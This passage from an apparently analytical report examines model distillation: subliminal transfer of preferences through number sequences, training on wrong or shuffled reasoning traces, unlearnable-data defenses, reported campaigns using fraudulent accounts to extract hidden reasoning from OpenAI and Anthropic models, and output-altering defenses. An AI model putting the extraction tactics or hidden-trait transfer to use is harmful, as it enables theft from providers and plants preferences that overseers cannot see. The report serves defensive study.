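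*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) describes image classifiers trained on pictures that looked mislabeled to people. Each picture was changed slightly so that an existing classifier would put it in a different class, and was then labeled with that class. When the new labels were chosen at random, the classifiers trained on them got 63.3 percent of ordinary pictures right, compared with 95.3 percent after normal training and 10 percent for guessing. In a harder version, each class was given one fixed wrong label, so that all dogs, for example, had the same wrong label. A classifier that relied on the visible shapes would then fail on almost every ordinary picture, but these classifiers scored 43.7 percent. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions whether non-robust features, the predictive patterns that such slight changes can alter, are as useful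 as this result suggests. The classifiers still learned to recognize dogs from examples that would have misled a person.

### Numbers that carry a preference

Text can contain hidden patterns too. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes an experiment by Cloud and colleagues (2025) in which a teacher model is told "You are obsessed with cats" and then continues sequences of numbers such as "845, 778, 982". The numbers contain no mention of cats, but a student model trained on them sometimes acquires the same preference and answers a question about its favorite animal with "Purrfect! Cats, of course!" Cloud and colleagues found this effect, called subliminal learning, in GPT-4o, GPT-4.1-class models and Qwen2.5-7B.

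In the original experiments, the effect depended on the teacher and student starting from the same model. A short calculation for small changes shows why this helps. Let the shared starting parameters be θ₀ and the teacher's be θ₀ + *d*, where *d* includes the change that made it like cats. On any prompt, the teacher's outputs differ from the student's by about *Jd*, where *J* holds the derivatives of the outputs with respect to the parameters. A student that takes a small gradient step to reduce the squared difference moves by an amount proportional to *J*ᵀ*Jd*. The inner product of that step with the teacher's own change is

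$$d^{\top} J^{\top} J\, d = \lVert Jd \rVert^2 \ge 0$$

So the step never points away from the teacher's change, even if the prompt is only a request for numbers. If the student started from different parameters, they would play different roles, and there would be no reason to expect the directions to agree.

In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) tested how much of the starting model the teacher and student have to share. They used small open models from the Pythia and OLMo families, which let them vary the initial weights and the pretraining data separately. They trained teachers to favor an animal, had them generate number sequences, and trained students on the filtered sequences. Control students trained on numbers from a teacher with no such preference. The table shows how often a student gave the animal a higher probability than every control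 did, and the median gain among those successful runs only.

| Teacher and student | Runs above every control | Median gain, percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Pythia, same initial weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Pythia, different initial weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Same OLMo model | 86% | 9.6 |
| OLMo, different initial weights and data | 37% | 2.5 |
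| One Pythia, one OLMo | 14% | 2.5 |

Transfer from teacher to student doesn't require a shared starting model, but it is much stronger with one. Between different Pythia models, the strongest transfer often came after the student had trained for so long that it got worse at ordinary language. When students instead trained on the teacher's token probabilities, pairs with the same starting model had no consistent advantage, but outsiders don't normally see those probabilities.

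Part of the signal is simply how often certain numbers occur. Tang and colleagues replaced every number in the training text with a random draw that matched only how often the teacher's first numbers occurred. This kept 40 to 92 percent of the transfer in Pythia, but only 5 to 36 percent in OLMo. They also observed transfer when they trained all the weights of a Pythia model, and so disputed the idea that the effect comes from LoRA, a method that trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original weights unchanged.

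Other follow-ups found the effect in more ordinary outputs. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) reports transfer in eight new training tasks. In one of them, summarization, a preference for whales passed to the student almost every time, but a preference for giraffes never did. In *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026), Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues used students trained on number sequences as the text encoder of an image generator, which then drew the preferred animal more often.

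These results support the dual-use argument a little. They show that a student model can learn something from a text that no reader could find there, and that a model can still learn about a topic after every mention of it has been deleted. They support the copying claim much less, because a liking for whales is a preference rather than a mathematical skill, and because a rival usually starts from a different model, where transfer through numbers is weak.

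### Wrong and irrelevant reasoning

A rival is more likely to want reasoning traces, which can also teach a student model even when they are incorrect. In *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 4,618 correct math traces from an open reasoning model, then repeated the training with damaged or incorrect traces.

| Training text | Average of four math benchmarks | AIME 2024 |
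|---|---|---|
| None | 54.2 | 16.7 |
| Correct traces | 66.3 | 40.0 |
| Traces with wrong final answers | 63.1 | 30.0 |
| 70% of digits replaced at random | 62.0 | 30.0 |
| All digits replaced at random | 2.7 | 0.0 |
| "Wait" and similar remarks removed | 63.0 | 33.3 |
| All steps shuffled | 56.1 | 23.3 |
| All steps deleted, written solution kept | 49.5 | 13.3 |

The paper reports an average of 56.7 for the untuned model, but its four scores average 54.2. Measured from 54.2, training on traces that reached wrong answers gave about three quarters of the gain from correct ones. Li and colleagues conclude that the structure of a trace matters and the content of its steps hardly does. That is too strong, since replacing every digit ruined the student model's performance, but shuffling the steps did hurt performance far more than using traces with wrong answers.

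The rewording by Ding and colleagues removed remarks like "Wait" and also moved conclusions ahead of their reasoning. In Li and colleagues' experiment, removing such remarks lowered performance by 3.3 points, and shuffling the steps lowered it by 10.2. The change of order may therefore have caused most of the drop in Ding and colleagues' experiment too.

Larger collections give similar results. *Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words* (2026) compares training on 22,222 correct traces with training on 25,778 incorrect ones. It finds that the incorrect traces provide most of the improvement in mathematics and also work well in science and coding.

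Chandra, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) found in *Shape of Thought* that small student models did better on competition math after training on a larger model's wrong solutions than on correct solutions written by people. They suggest that this is because a wrong answer often follows many correct steps, and because a student learns more easily from a similar model's text than from text by people. Correctness mattered more in Countdown, an arithmetic game the students could hardly play beforehand. Three students scored between 16 and 21 percent after training on wrong solutions, and between 34 and 38 percent after training on correct ones. Wrong solutions may work best when a student already has most of the skill and only needs to learn to use it.

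Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Semantics*, trained small transformers from scratch to find paths through mazes on a 30-by-30 grid. Each training example contained a maze, a trace of the steps a standard search algorithm took to solve it, and a correct path. For one set of models, they swapped the traces between examples, so that each trace described a search through a different maze.

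Models trained only on mazes and paths solved 10.0 percent of new mazes. Models also trained on correct search records solved 79.9 percent, and models trained on swapped records solved 83.3 percent. The models trained on swapped records wrote their own records before giving a path, but none of these was a valid search of the maze. As the researchers increased the share of swapped records, accuracy fell, then recovered as the share approached 100 percent. They conclude that consistency matters more than meaning. The extra tokens may simply give the model more computation before it answers.

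These mazes are far from ordinary language, though the researchers got broadly similar results when they fine-tuned Qwen3-8B. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) reports that shuffling 10 percent of the tokens in some sentences of grade-school math traces barely affected the student model's accuracy, but heavier shuffling lowered it progressively more. The paper also warns against concluding that traces don't matter, because a model that writes an invalid trace may still be doing useful computation internally.

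All these traces harm a customer who relies on them, but student models still learn from them. A provider that put errors into its reasoning could therefore hurt its customers more than its rivals, as happened when Jiang replaced 30 percent of a teacher model's responses with wrong ones.

### Traces that people find clearer

Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025), in *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?*, compared readers with students directly. They used questions about which events happened at the same time, to be answered from a list of facts. Four small models trained on four kinds of trace, always with correct answers:

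- the original reasoning of DeepSeek R1;
- short summaries of that reasoning by GPT-4o-mini;
- explanations that GPT-4o-mini wrote after seeing the reasoning and the answer;
- traces in which a program had picked out the relevant facts.

For each kind, 25 people read five examples and rated them from 1 to 5. R1's reasoning scored 3.46 on whether readers could follow each step without confusion, compared with 4.28 for the explanations, 4.54 for the summaries and 4.84 for the program's traces. But training on R1's reasoning gave the highest accuracy on three of the four models, while the program's traces were among the worst for training, along with a set of deliberately incorrect traces.

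This comes closer to a counterexample than the evidence about wrong traces, because the texts that people liked best taught the student models least. But the texts also differ in how much they contain. Someone who can compare two dates needs only the relevant facts, while a student model may need to see the comparison. A provider that served the program's traces would be protecting itself by leaving steps out, as with the written solutions in Ren and colleagues' experiments, not by showing the same steps in a form that only people can use.

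### Pictures that people recognize and models fail to learn

Image researchers have made data that remains just as useful to people but can't train a standard classifier. In *Unlearnable Examples*, Huang, Ma and colleagues (2021) wanted to let people post photographs online without helping anyone train a face recognition system. Their method adds faint noise that makes each picture too easy to classify. A classifier learns from its errors, so if the noise brings its error on a picture close to zero, that picture barely changes the classifier's parameters.

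The researchers look for noise δ and parameters θ that both lower the loss on the correct label *y*:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}\left[\min_{\lVert\delta\rVert \le \epsilon} L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\,y\big)\right]$$

They alternate between two steps:

1. Train a classifier briefly on the pictures with their current noise.
2. Adjust the noise in each picture to lower the classifier's loss further, without moving any color value by more than 8 on a scale of 0 to 255.

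They stop when the classifier makes almost no errors on the noisy pictures. The pictures' owner then publishes only these versions. Anyone can still see that a picture shows a bird, but a new classifier can reach a low training loss by responding to the noise.

A ResNet-18 classifier trained on clean CIFAR-10 pictures classified 94.77 percent of ordinary test pictures correctly. When it was trained on versions protected with added noise, its accuracy was 19.93 percent. Noise made with ResNet-18 also worked against other classifiers, and the accuracy of one fell from 95.04 to 20.25 percent. Using the same noise pattern for every picture in a class lowered ResNet-18's accuracy further, to 16.42 percent. The pattern then acts as a label, so the classifier does poorly on ordinary pictures without it, such as a picture of a bird.

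These pictures are useful to people but hard for a standard model to learn from. So the principle that anything informative to a person is informative to a learner fails for some learners, and not only on artificial problems like parity.

The effect is fragile, though. When Huang and colleagues protected 80 percent of the pictures and left the rest clean, the classifier scored 86.85 percent. Training on the clean pictures alone gave 84.30 percent, so the protected pictures added little, but the classifier could score well without them. Adversarial training, which exposes a classifier to small hostile changes so that it relies on robust features, raised its score on protected data to 79 percent.

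Pretraining is a bigger problem for any comparison with language models. *Channel-Level Semantic Perturbations* (2026) repeated the test with a classifier that started from random weights. The classifier scored 18.47 percent, so the original effect has held up under those conditions. But every protection method in that study was much weaker against pretrained models. *When Priors Backfire* (2026) gives a likely reason. A pretrained model already responds to shapes and objects, so it can connect the real content to the label instead of relying on the noise. The protection grew stronger as the researchers removed more of the pretraining. A rival's language model is trained on a vast amount of text before it is trained on any stolen responses, so it resembles the classifiers against which these methods work worst.

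### Carrying the idea over to text

*Make Text Unlearnable* (2023) applied the same two-step optimization to text, searching for word changes instead of small pixel adjustments. *Towards Operationalizing Right to Data Protection* (2024) aims to produce text that keeps its meaning but leaves any model trained on it unable to handle ordinary examples. Its method, RegText, adds rare words associated with a task. For example, if a rare word appeared mainly in favorable film reviews, a model could learn to rely on that word and do badly on reviews without it. *TextCloak* (2026) extends this work to training language models on instructions and reasoning.

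*A Survey on Unlearnable Data* (2025) attributes the difficulty of protecting text to its discrete and structured nature. A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 color values, each of which can move by up to 8 steps in either direction without anyone noticing, and the gradient shows which way to move each one. A word like "three" can't be moved slightly along a gradient. The nearest alternatives are other whole words, and "four" would make Jack's answer wrong. A defender has to try substitutions and check that the text still makes sense, and readers can see every change.

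Text does leave some room for models to learn from features that people ignore. A long explanation with 100 places where either of two words would do has about 10³⁰ versions, and the experiments with number sequences show that apparently arbitrary choices can affect a student model. Tang and colleagues cite other work in which preferences passed between model families through filtered prose. But picking up an unwanted preference doesn't stop a student from learning the mathematics in the same text.

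Distillation also differs from image classification because a provider can alter only the response, not the customer's prompt, whereas the owner of a photograph can add noise to the input from which a classifier predicts a label. Any misleading shortcut must therefore let the student predict a later part of the response from an earlier part. For example, if each explanation begins with its conclusion, the student sees the correct conclusion first during training and only has to learn how to justify it. On a new problem, it has to produce the conclusion before doing any reasoning. A provider can create this shortcut without hiding anything from the reader, and it could be why Ding and colleagues' reordered traces taught students less.

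### Restating the text in ordinary form

A rival can rewrite the text before training on it. If people can follow an explanation, a capable language model can probably read it too and restate the content in a conventional way. This would remove unusual words and misplaced conclusions. If this reply is right, a defense that changes only the form of a text fails against anyone who restates it.

Some evidence supports the reply. Chandra and colleagues had a language model paraphrase solutions written by people, and students learned more from the paraphrases than from the originals. The human solutions were correct and clear, but their wording was less predictable to the students. Paraphrasing can therefore remove an obstacle that lies only in the wording. In Jiang's study, students learned about as much from paraphrases as from the teacher's original responses. But neither study started with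 text designed to resist training, so neither shows how well paraphrasing would work against such a defense.

The restating model has to understand the text, which is usually easier than writing it. A provider whose customers aren't specialists has to write clearly enough for ordinary readers to follow, and a rival's model can probably follow too. This is less certain when the customers are experts, since a mathematician might accept a terse proof that a small model would expand incorrectly. But some errors may not matter much. The errors that Jiang's paraphrasing model introduced barely affected the student, and the results for wrong traces also suggest that students tolerate a fair number of errors.

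Some customers use a model's output without reading it. Someone who only wants to run a program doesn't care if its variables have meaningless names and its logic is convoluted. A rival's model trained on that program then has to learn from code that no person needed to understand. The model can rename the variables fairly easily, but recovering a clear design from tangled code may be hard.

Restating also costs money. As a rule of thumb, a model with *N* parameters needs about 2*N* arithmetic operations to read or write one token and about 6*N* to train on one. If a model of the student's size restates a text at the same length, reading and writing take about 4*N* operations per token. Three passes of training on the result take 18*N*, so restating adds about 22 percent to the computation. A restating model ten times larger would need 40*N*, bringing the total to more than three times that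 of training alone. The real cost would be somewhat higher because computers generate text less efficiently than they train on it. For a rival that has already paid the provider for every response, this expense is noticeable but not prohibitive.

Missing content is a much greater obstacle. Li and colleagues deleted the steps of each trace, leaving a complete written solution, often with a long explanation, but student models trained on these solutions did worse than the untuned model. A restating model could reword such a solution in many ways without recovering the teacher's false starts and checks.

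How much this matters depends on how much of the missing reasoning the restating model can supply. Given only "37000×3×9=999000", almost any current model could add that a year has three four-month periods. On a hard competition problem, a model that could supply all the missing reasoning would hardly need the teacher. For problems between these extremes, a correct answer can still help. The rival can have its own model attempt the problem many times and keep the attempts that reach the right answer, in which case the rival's model produces the reasoning and the teacher only provides a way to select it.

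## What AI companies have seen in practice

A rival can get correct answers from ordinary responses and use them to check its own model's attempts. Providers can see what suspicious accounts request, which gives them some evidence of whether rivals want such responses. OpenAI has also trained student models to measure how much more they learn from its hidden reasoning than from the text it shows customers.

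### OpenAI's comparison of two students

OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, published on November 20, 2026, describes an internal study of how cybersecurity skills pass from one model to another. A teacher model in the class of GPT-6 Astra, the company's flagship, worked on programming and defensive security tasks. One student model trained on what customers normally see: final responses, summaries of the reasoning, and tool interactions (the commands a model sends to other programs and the results). A second student, which started from the same pretrained model, had access to the teacher's exact reasoning traces.

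OpenAI tested both students, gave them a light round of reinforcement learning, and tested them again. One of the two benchmarks, ExploitBench, measures how far a model can get in exploiting known weaknesses in software, such as programs used in browsers. A Japanese news article, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの「推論」抜き取り対策を公表 攻撃の成功率は社内試験で54％から0.2％に* (2026), reports these scores from OpenAI's results:

| Percent | Visible text | Exact traces |
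|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench, before reinforcement learning | 13.9 | 20.3 |
| ExploitBench, after | 26.2 | 36.0 |
| SEC-bench Pro, before | 1.5 | 13.3 |
| SEC-bench Pro, after | 30.6 | 38.4 |
| ExploitBench, after, with a small token budget | 18.0 | 13.6 |

The token budget limits how much a student can write during the test and is unrelated to the cost of training it. The first four rows use the largest budget, about 520,000 tokens by a weighted count, and the last row uses about 16,000. OKDiario's Spanish article *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos* (2026) reports that after reinforcement learning, the student with exact traces was ahead only at the largest budget, and the other student did better at smaller ones. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Strengthens AI Model Safeguards Against Unauthorised Attacks* describes the result more favorably, saying the advantage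 persisted "at higher inference budgets".

The student trained on exact traces may have reached its output limit before finishing. Students learn to reason at length from long traces, and a model cut off halfway through a long attempt may score worse than one that takes a shorter route. If so, exact traces are most valuable to a rival willing to pay for a lot of computation on each problem. Someone looking for a serious software vulnerability might well be willing, since a single success can justify many expensive attempts.

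The study doesn't measure how much the student learned from the visible text. OpenAI uses the student trained on that text as the baseline and measures how much more the traces add. The figures in 日本時事新聞 include no score for the student before any training, or for a copy that had only reinforcement learning. If such a copy would have scored 25 percent on ExploitBench, the visible text would have added about 1 point and the exact traces 11. If it would have scored 5 percent, the visible text would have added 21 points and the traces 31, so a rival could have got about two thirds of the benefit without any hidden reasoning.

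After training on the teacher's visible text, the student scored 1.5 percent on SEC-bench Pro, so the text can have added at most 1.5 points by that stage. After reinforcement learning, it scored 30.6 percent. Either reinforcement learning produced nearly all of this gain, or the visible text had prepared the student to benefit from it in a way the first test didn't detect. The second explanation is plausible, given Javaheri and colleagues' results from combining the two methods in mathematics. Deciding between them would require a student trained with reinforcement learning but without the teacher's text.

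The gap between the two students also narrowed in relative terms. Before reinforcement learning, the student with exact traces scored almost nine times as high on SEC-bench Pro as the other, but afterward it scored only about a quarter higher. So a rival that can do its own reinforcement learning may lose less by not having the traces than a comparison after supervised training alone suggests. This result comes from one student model, and OpenAI plans to test others.

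The visible text in this study was also more detailed than the written solutions in Ren and colleagues' experiment, which taught student models little competition mathematics. The record of a programming task shows which files the model opened, what it changed, which test failed and what it tried next. If the commands run on the customer's computer, the provider has to send them there, so it can't hide those steps as it hides a reasoning trace.

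### What collectors asked for

In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of collecting responses from its Claude models. According to Wildeford and Bearman's *China Is Reverse-Engineering America's Best AI Models*, Anthropic counted over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic attributed most of the exchanges to MiniMax and said the target was agentic coding and tool use, in which a model works through a task over many steps using other programs.

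The ordinary output for these tasks shows much of the work, so the collectors' choice to target them fits the claim that useful text is also wanted as training data. But some of their prompts, such as the data-analysis example that Anthropic published, went beyond ordinary requests and asked for complete reasoning. They may have done this to make the visible response show more of the work than a typical customer would need.

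In September 2026, Anthropic made an accusation that bears more directly on ordinary use. According to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign*, Anthropic said that Moonshot had relayed almost 300,000 requests from its own customers to Anthropic over ten days, through 5,380 fraudulent accounts. A Russian article, Хакер's *В OpenAI заявляют, что прервали кампанию по дистилляции, связанную с Moonshot AI* (2026), adds that the customers believed they were talking to Kimi, Moonshot's own model. Anthropic says Moonshot kept some of these conversations and used them to train a reasoning model.

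If that is true, the same responses answered customers' questions and then served as training examples. The people who wrote the prompts did so to get help with their own work, not to train a model. Still, 300,000 is the number of requests relayed, not the number used for training, and Moonshot may have relayed them mainly to give its customers better answers. Anthropic also says Moonshot recovered full reasoning traces from Claude, so the visible responses may have been only part of what it wanted.

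Developers' own publications are better evidence on this point, because nobody has to infer who collected the text or why. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, company disclosures and other documents, and The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* carries its findings. The documents describe several projects that used American models' output as training material:

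- Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, had a second OpenAI model translate them, and assembled 10,750 bilingual examples to train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B.
- Alibaba researchers used GPT-4 and GPT-4o to write training material in languages other than Chinese. They refined and scored the responses before training smaller Qwen models on them.
- Researchers from Shanghai Jiao Tong University and the food-delivery company Meituan had GPT-4o write plans for coordinating several AI agents on programming problems, and used the plans to train a smaller model to do the same.

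GPT-4 and GPT-4o don't produce a separate hidden trace, so the second and third projects relied on the kind of text any customer could get. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that the appeal is being able to use one expensive query repeatedly. Alibaba's scoring step suggests that real collectors may be selective, like Allouah and colleagues' adaptive student.

Developers outside China also train on other models' outputs. In Interconnects' *The distillation panic*, Nathan Lambert calls distillation an industry standard technique. He writes that much of the training of Nvidia's latest Nemotron models relied on Chinese open-weight models (models that anyone can download and run), and that the Olmo models he helped build at the research institute Ai2 learned from a mix of open and closed models. His account of Olmo is useful because he is describing his own team's choices. The Nemotron example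 is weaker evidence about ordinary answers, because someone running an open-weight reasoning model can usually collect its reasoning traces as well.

A teacher model's output can also be useful for training when it explains nothing. OpenAI points out that a model can learn from another model's judgments about which answers are better, as well as from its answers and reasoning. A rival developer could ask the teacher to compare two attempts by the rival's own model and use the verdict in training, even if the verdict is only "the second". The same short answer is useful to a customer who wants a comparison. According to 日本時事新聞, OpenAI's revised usage policies, which took effect on November 20, forbid using its models or their output to grade, rank or select data for a competing model.

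### Attempts to get the hidden reasoning

The companies place the most value on text that customers don't see. OpenAI calls reasoning traces "especially valuable training data for another model" because they can contain information that the final answer leaves out. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* (September 2026) describes a campaign that targeted these traces.

The campaign began in early July and peaked on July 24 and 25, when more than 4,000 users sent over 16,000 requests designed to extract reasoning. Хакер reports that OpenAI later found similar activity from accounts belonging to 15,000 users and stopped the campaign on July 28. OpenAI hasn't said how many of the 16,000 requests succeeded.

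The 16,000 requests are a small number next to the 16 million exchanges Anthropic reported, but a collector needs far fewer examples if each contains a full trace. Ren and colleagues' student came close to its teacher in math after training on about 20,000. A collector who succeeded with most of the 16,000 requests could have gathered a dataset of similar size in two days, though its value would depend on the problems and the student.

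Both companies report that they have since made such collection much harder. OpenAI tested its protections with six attacking models that adjusted their approach as they went. Their average success rate at recovering reasoning from an earlier request fell from 54.0 percent against GPT-6 Astra with its original protections to 0.2 percent against GPT-6.2 Astra. For reasoning from the current request, it fell from 22.9 to 0.9 percent. OpenAI made these measurements itself, and the target model changed along with the protections.

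On October 12, 2026, Anthropic announced that new measures had cut the amount of reasoning extracted through its own platform by a factor of 10 to 100, or more, 日本時事新聞 reports. Anthropic can count only the extraction it recognizes, and even a large cut may leave a useful amount. A collector who had been getting two million traces would still get 20,000 after a hundredfold reduction, about as many as Ren and colleagues used.

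Customers bear some of the burden, even though neither company deliberately made its visible answers worse. Anthropic says it mistakenly blocks fewer than 0.1 percent of legitimate requests, but it charges for blocked requests and has made some developers change their programs. OpenAI's announcement gives no equivalent error rate. OpenAI's new models discard earlier reasoning if a developer's program rewrites the preceding conversation, for example by shortening a tool's results. The model then has to think again, which costs more, takes longer and can lower answer quality.

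The effort companies put into hiding reasoning traces is evidence that they consider the traces valuable, but they may still consider visible text a risk. Reasoning is the part of the output they can hide without giving customers a worse explanation. They also act against people who collect ordinary responses. OpenAI says its measures against unauthorized distillation affect between thousands and tens of thousands of accounts each week.

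### How much the accused models gained

Demand for a teacher model's text doesn't prove that training on it helped. A developer may collect millions of responses because they are cheap and it might later regret not having them, then discard most of them. Some data even makes the student model worse, as bare answers did in Jiang's study, and the developer may not find this out until it has paid for the data.

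The companies making the accusations also have an interest in the outcome. They compete with the developers they accuse, and OpenAI used its November announcement to support tighter controls on chip exports, as well as sanctions against foreign actors that extract capabilities from American models. This is a reason to be more careful with the companies' claims about who sent the requests and what the recipients gained, though it doesn't make their counts of requests wrong.

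OpenAI links the core of the July campaign to people associated with Moonshot but isn't sure that all the operators belonged to one group. According to Tom's Hardware, in July Moonshot denied making Kimi K3 by distillation, and Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, thought it too soon to know if Moonshot had used his company's models in this way.

Outside researchers have looked for signs of copying. They collected reasoning from proprietary models on 90 questions, then gave open-weight models the first few words of that reasoning and compared the continuations. Kimi K3's continuations were often strikingly similar to those of Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol, according to The Indian Express' *Can an AI model’s ‘reasoning’ be extracted?*. A DeepSeek model and Inkling, from the American company Thinking Machines, showed no such similarity to Claude. The researchers concluded that their work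 "cannot causally establish distillation". Even if it could, similar wording would not show how much distillation had improved Kimi K3's abilities.

People disagree about how much distillation helps. One American official told Reuters that the US government considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with American ones. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations called it one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. No outsider has measured how much any accused model gained. Doing so would require training the model again in the same way but without the collected text.

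ByteDance, which says it has chosen not to distill, has given the most specific estimate of any developer. Zhu Wenjia, who works on the later stages of its model training, said in December 2026 that adding several trillion tokens of high-quality distilled data at that stage quickly makes a model much more capable, according to IT之家's *字节朱文佳回应“Seed 为何不蒸馏* (2026). By comparison, the 16 million exchanges that Anthropic reported would total only 160 billion tokens at 10,000 tokens each.

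Zhu expects distillation to become less valuable as models do more of their thinking in internal states instead of readable words. Another reason to avoid it, he says, is that a team that has added a lot of distilled data can no longer easily tell how good its own pretraining was. This also helps explain why reliable estimates are scarce.

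## What the claim implies for defenses that alter outputs

A provider can compare defenses without knowing how much the accused companies gained from other models' text, which nobody outside those companies knows. The break-even ratio requires only the student's loss and the teacher's loss, and a useful defense needs a ratio well above 1. The ratio comes from *ADS-C* (Ullah and Khojasteh, 2026), which studies whether antidistillation sampling, designed for language models, also protects image classifiers.

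### The test on image classifiers

A classifier returns a probability for every class, such as 92 percent for "dog" and 5 percent for "cat". Most customers read only the top class, but a rival can train on all the probabilities, which also show which classes the teacher treats as similar. As in the language version, the defense compares two slightly different copies of a proxy student to estimate which probabilities would mislead a student if they were higher, then raises those probabilities.

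This failed the test. At a medium strength on CIFAR-100, a dataset of small images in 100 classes, the student lost 5.9 points and the teacher lost 12.2, a ratio of 0.48. On CIFAR-10, the losses were 9.6 and 11.3, a ratio of 0.85.

The defense did badly because it ignored how sure the teacher was of each picture. Let *z_t* be the teacher's raw score for its top class and *z_j* its score for another class *j*. Let *c_j* be the rate at which the defense closes the gap between them as its strength λ rises. The top class changes when λ passes

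$$\lambda^{*} = \min_{j:\,c_j>0} \frac{z_t - z_j}{c_j}$$

If "dog" leads "cat" by 3 and the defense narrows the gap by 10 for each unit of strength, the answer flips at a strength of 0.3. The customer then gets a wrong answer, while the student trains on two nearly equal probabilities, much as it would have just before the flip. On CIFAR-100, such flips caused all of the teacher's 12.2-point loss but only 3.1 points of the student's 5.9-point loss.

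Ullah and Khojasteh's own method, ADS-C, caps the strength for each picture just short of its flip point:

$$\lambda(x) = \mathrm{clip}\left(\min_{j:\,c_j>0} \frac{z_t - z_j - m}{c_j},\ 0,\ \lambda\right)$$

The clip keeps the result between zero and the strength the provider chose, and *m* is a safety margin of 0.05. For the dog, the cap is 0.295. The top class never changes, so the teacher's accuracy stays the same. The accuracy of students trained on the altered probabilities fell from 47.3 to 30.0 percent on CIFAR-100, from 81.4 to 51.8 on CIFAR-10, and from 47.8 to 34.5 on Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes.

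By that count the ratio is infinite, but a rival can ignore the probabilities and train on only the top label. Students trained this way scored 47.0 percent on CIFAR-100 and 81.6 percent on CIFAR-10, about the same as students trained on the original probabilities. ADS-C therefore distorts information that gave this rival no advantage, and leaves the top label, which customers want, as useful for training as before. Customers who use the probabilities, perhaps to decide which pictures a person should check, get distorted ones.

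Ullah and Khojasteh also lifted the cap for a random share of pictures, which makes some labels wrong. They let the rival train on either the labels or the probabilities, whichever worked better. On CIFAR-100, the ratio was 1.35 with the cap lifted for 10 percent of the pictures and 0.81 with it lifted for 70 percent. On CIFAR-10, it stayed between 0.97 and 1.07. When a defense has to damage the labels, the ratio is close to one, as the trade-off claim predicts.

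### The test on language models

The same test applies to defenses for text. The first row below uses Jiang's scores, and the other rows use scores from Allouah and colleagues. The ratios were calculated for this report.

| Defense and benchmark | Student | Teacher's loss, points | Student's loss, points | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working removed, MATH-500 | Passive | 65.8 | 36.4 | 0.55 |
| Antidistillation sampling, GSM8K | Passive | 5.1 | about 23 | 4.5 |
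| Antidistillation sampling, GSM8K | Adaptive | 5.1 | 5.2 | 1.0 |
| Product of experts, GSM8K | Passive | 5.6 | about 18 | 3.2 |
| Product of experts, GSM8K | Adaptive | 5.6 | 7.3 | 1.3 |

Neither sampling defense has a ratio reliably different from 1 against the adaptive student, because Allouah and colleagues' standard errors imply uncertainties of about 0.3 for antidistillation sampling and 0.2 for the product of experts. The classifier study gave similar figures once the rival could choose what to train on.

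The 0.55 is the least trustworthy number in the table, because it depends on Jiang's doubtful score for the teacher's stripped answers.

Losing a point of accuracy also increases errors by a larger proportion when accuracy starts higher. With antidistillation sampling, customers get 40 percent more wrong answers, while the adaptive student gives only 12 percent more. Accuracy doesn't measure readability either, which makes antidistillation sampling look better than it is.

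Serving a weaker model also wouldn't necessarily give a provider a ratio of 1. When Jiang mixed in wrong answers, customers lost far more accuracy in math than the student did, though that student may have had little to learn. If simply worsening the outputs harms a rival's student so little, a defense with a ratio of 1 is an improvement on serving a weaker model. Training a student on a genuinely weaker model that is as accurate as the defended teacher would settle this for each defense.

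### Coupling the randomness across accounts

The trade-off claim applies to defenses that make outputs worse. *Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling* (Diao, Gai and colleagues, 2026) describes a defense that keeps each output as good as before but tries to make the whole collection of outputs less useful for training. The defense is aimed at a company that spreads its requests over many accounts so that no single account looks suspicious.

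A language model's answer depends on the prompt and on the random numbers that choose among likely tokens. The same prompt with the same numbers gives the same answer. Normally every request gets fresh numbers, so fifty accounts asking about Jack's mileage may receive fifty different solutions. The defense chooses the numbers as follows:

1. Assign the prompt to one of many buckets, each holding prompts with similar meanings. The provider keeps the assignment secret.
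2. Count how many prompts this account has now sent to that bucket.
3. Compute a seed from the bucket and the count, and use it with a secret key to generate the random numbers.
4. Answer the prompt in the usual way with those numbers.

All accounts share one set of numbers for their first question in a bucket and another set for their second. Fifty accounts that each ask about Jack once, in the same words, therefore all get the same solution. A single customer who asks twice still gets two independent solutions.

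For any one account, each answer therefore has the same probability as it would without the defense, and successive answers remain independent, as long as the generated numbers are as good as random. This guarantee doesn't cover comparisons between accounts, so two pupils who submit the same essay prompt could receive the same essay. Diao and colleagues note that researchers who evaluate a model from many accounts would see less variety, and suggest giving them separate access.

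The effect on a collector is easiest to calculate for a model that takes no prompts. If *K* accounts make *T* requests each under the defense, the collector holds *KT* outputs but only *T* different ones. A standard bound on the gap between a student's training error and its error on new data is proportional to 1/√(*KT*) when the outputs are independent, but to 1/√*T* under the defense. With 50 accounts, the defense makes the bound about seven times larger.

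With prompts, the main term becomes 1/√(*NT*), where *N* is the number of buckets that the collector's prompts fall into. Extra accounts help little if *N* is much smaller than *K*. But this result assumes that two similar prompts with the same random numbers give similar answers. That is plausible for an image generator, because pictures can change gradually. In text, a slightly different prompt can change one early token, after which the two answers may have little in common. The theorem also gives only an upper limit on the gap, and a real student's gap may be smaller, so the evidence for text has to come from experiments.

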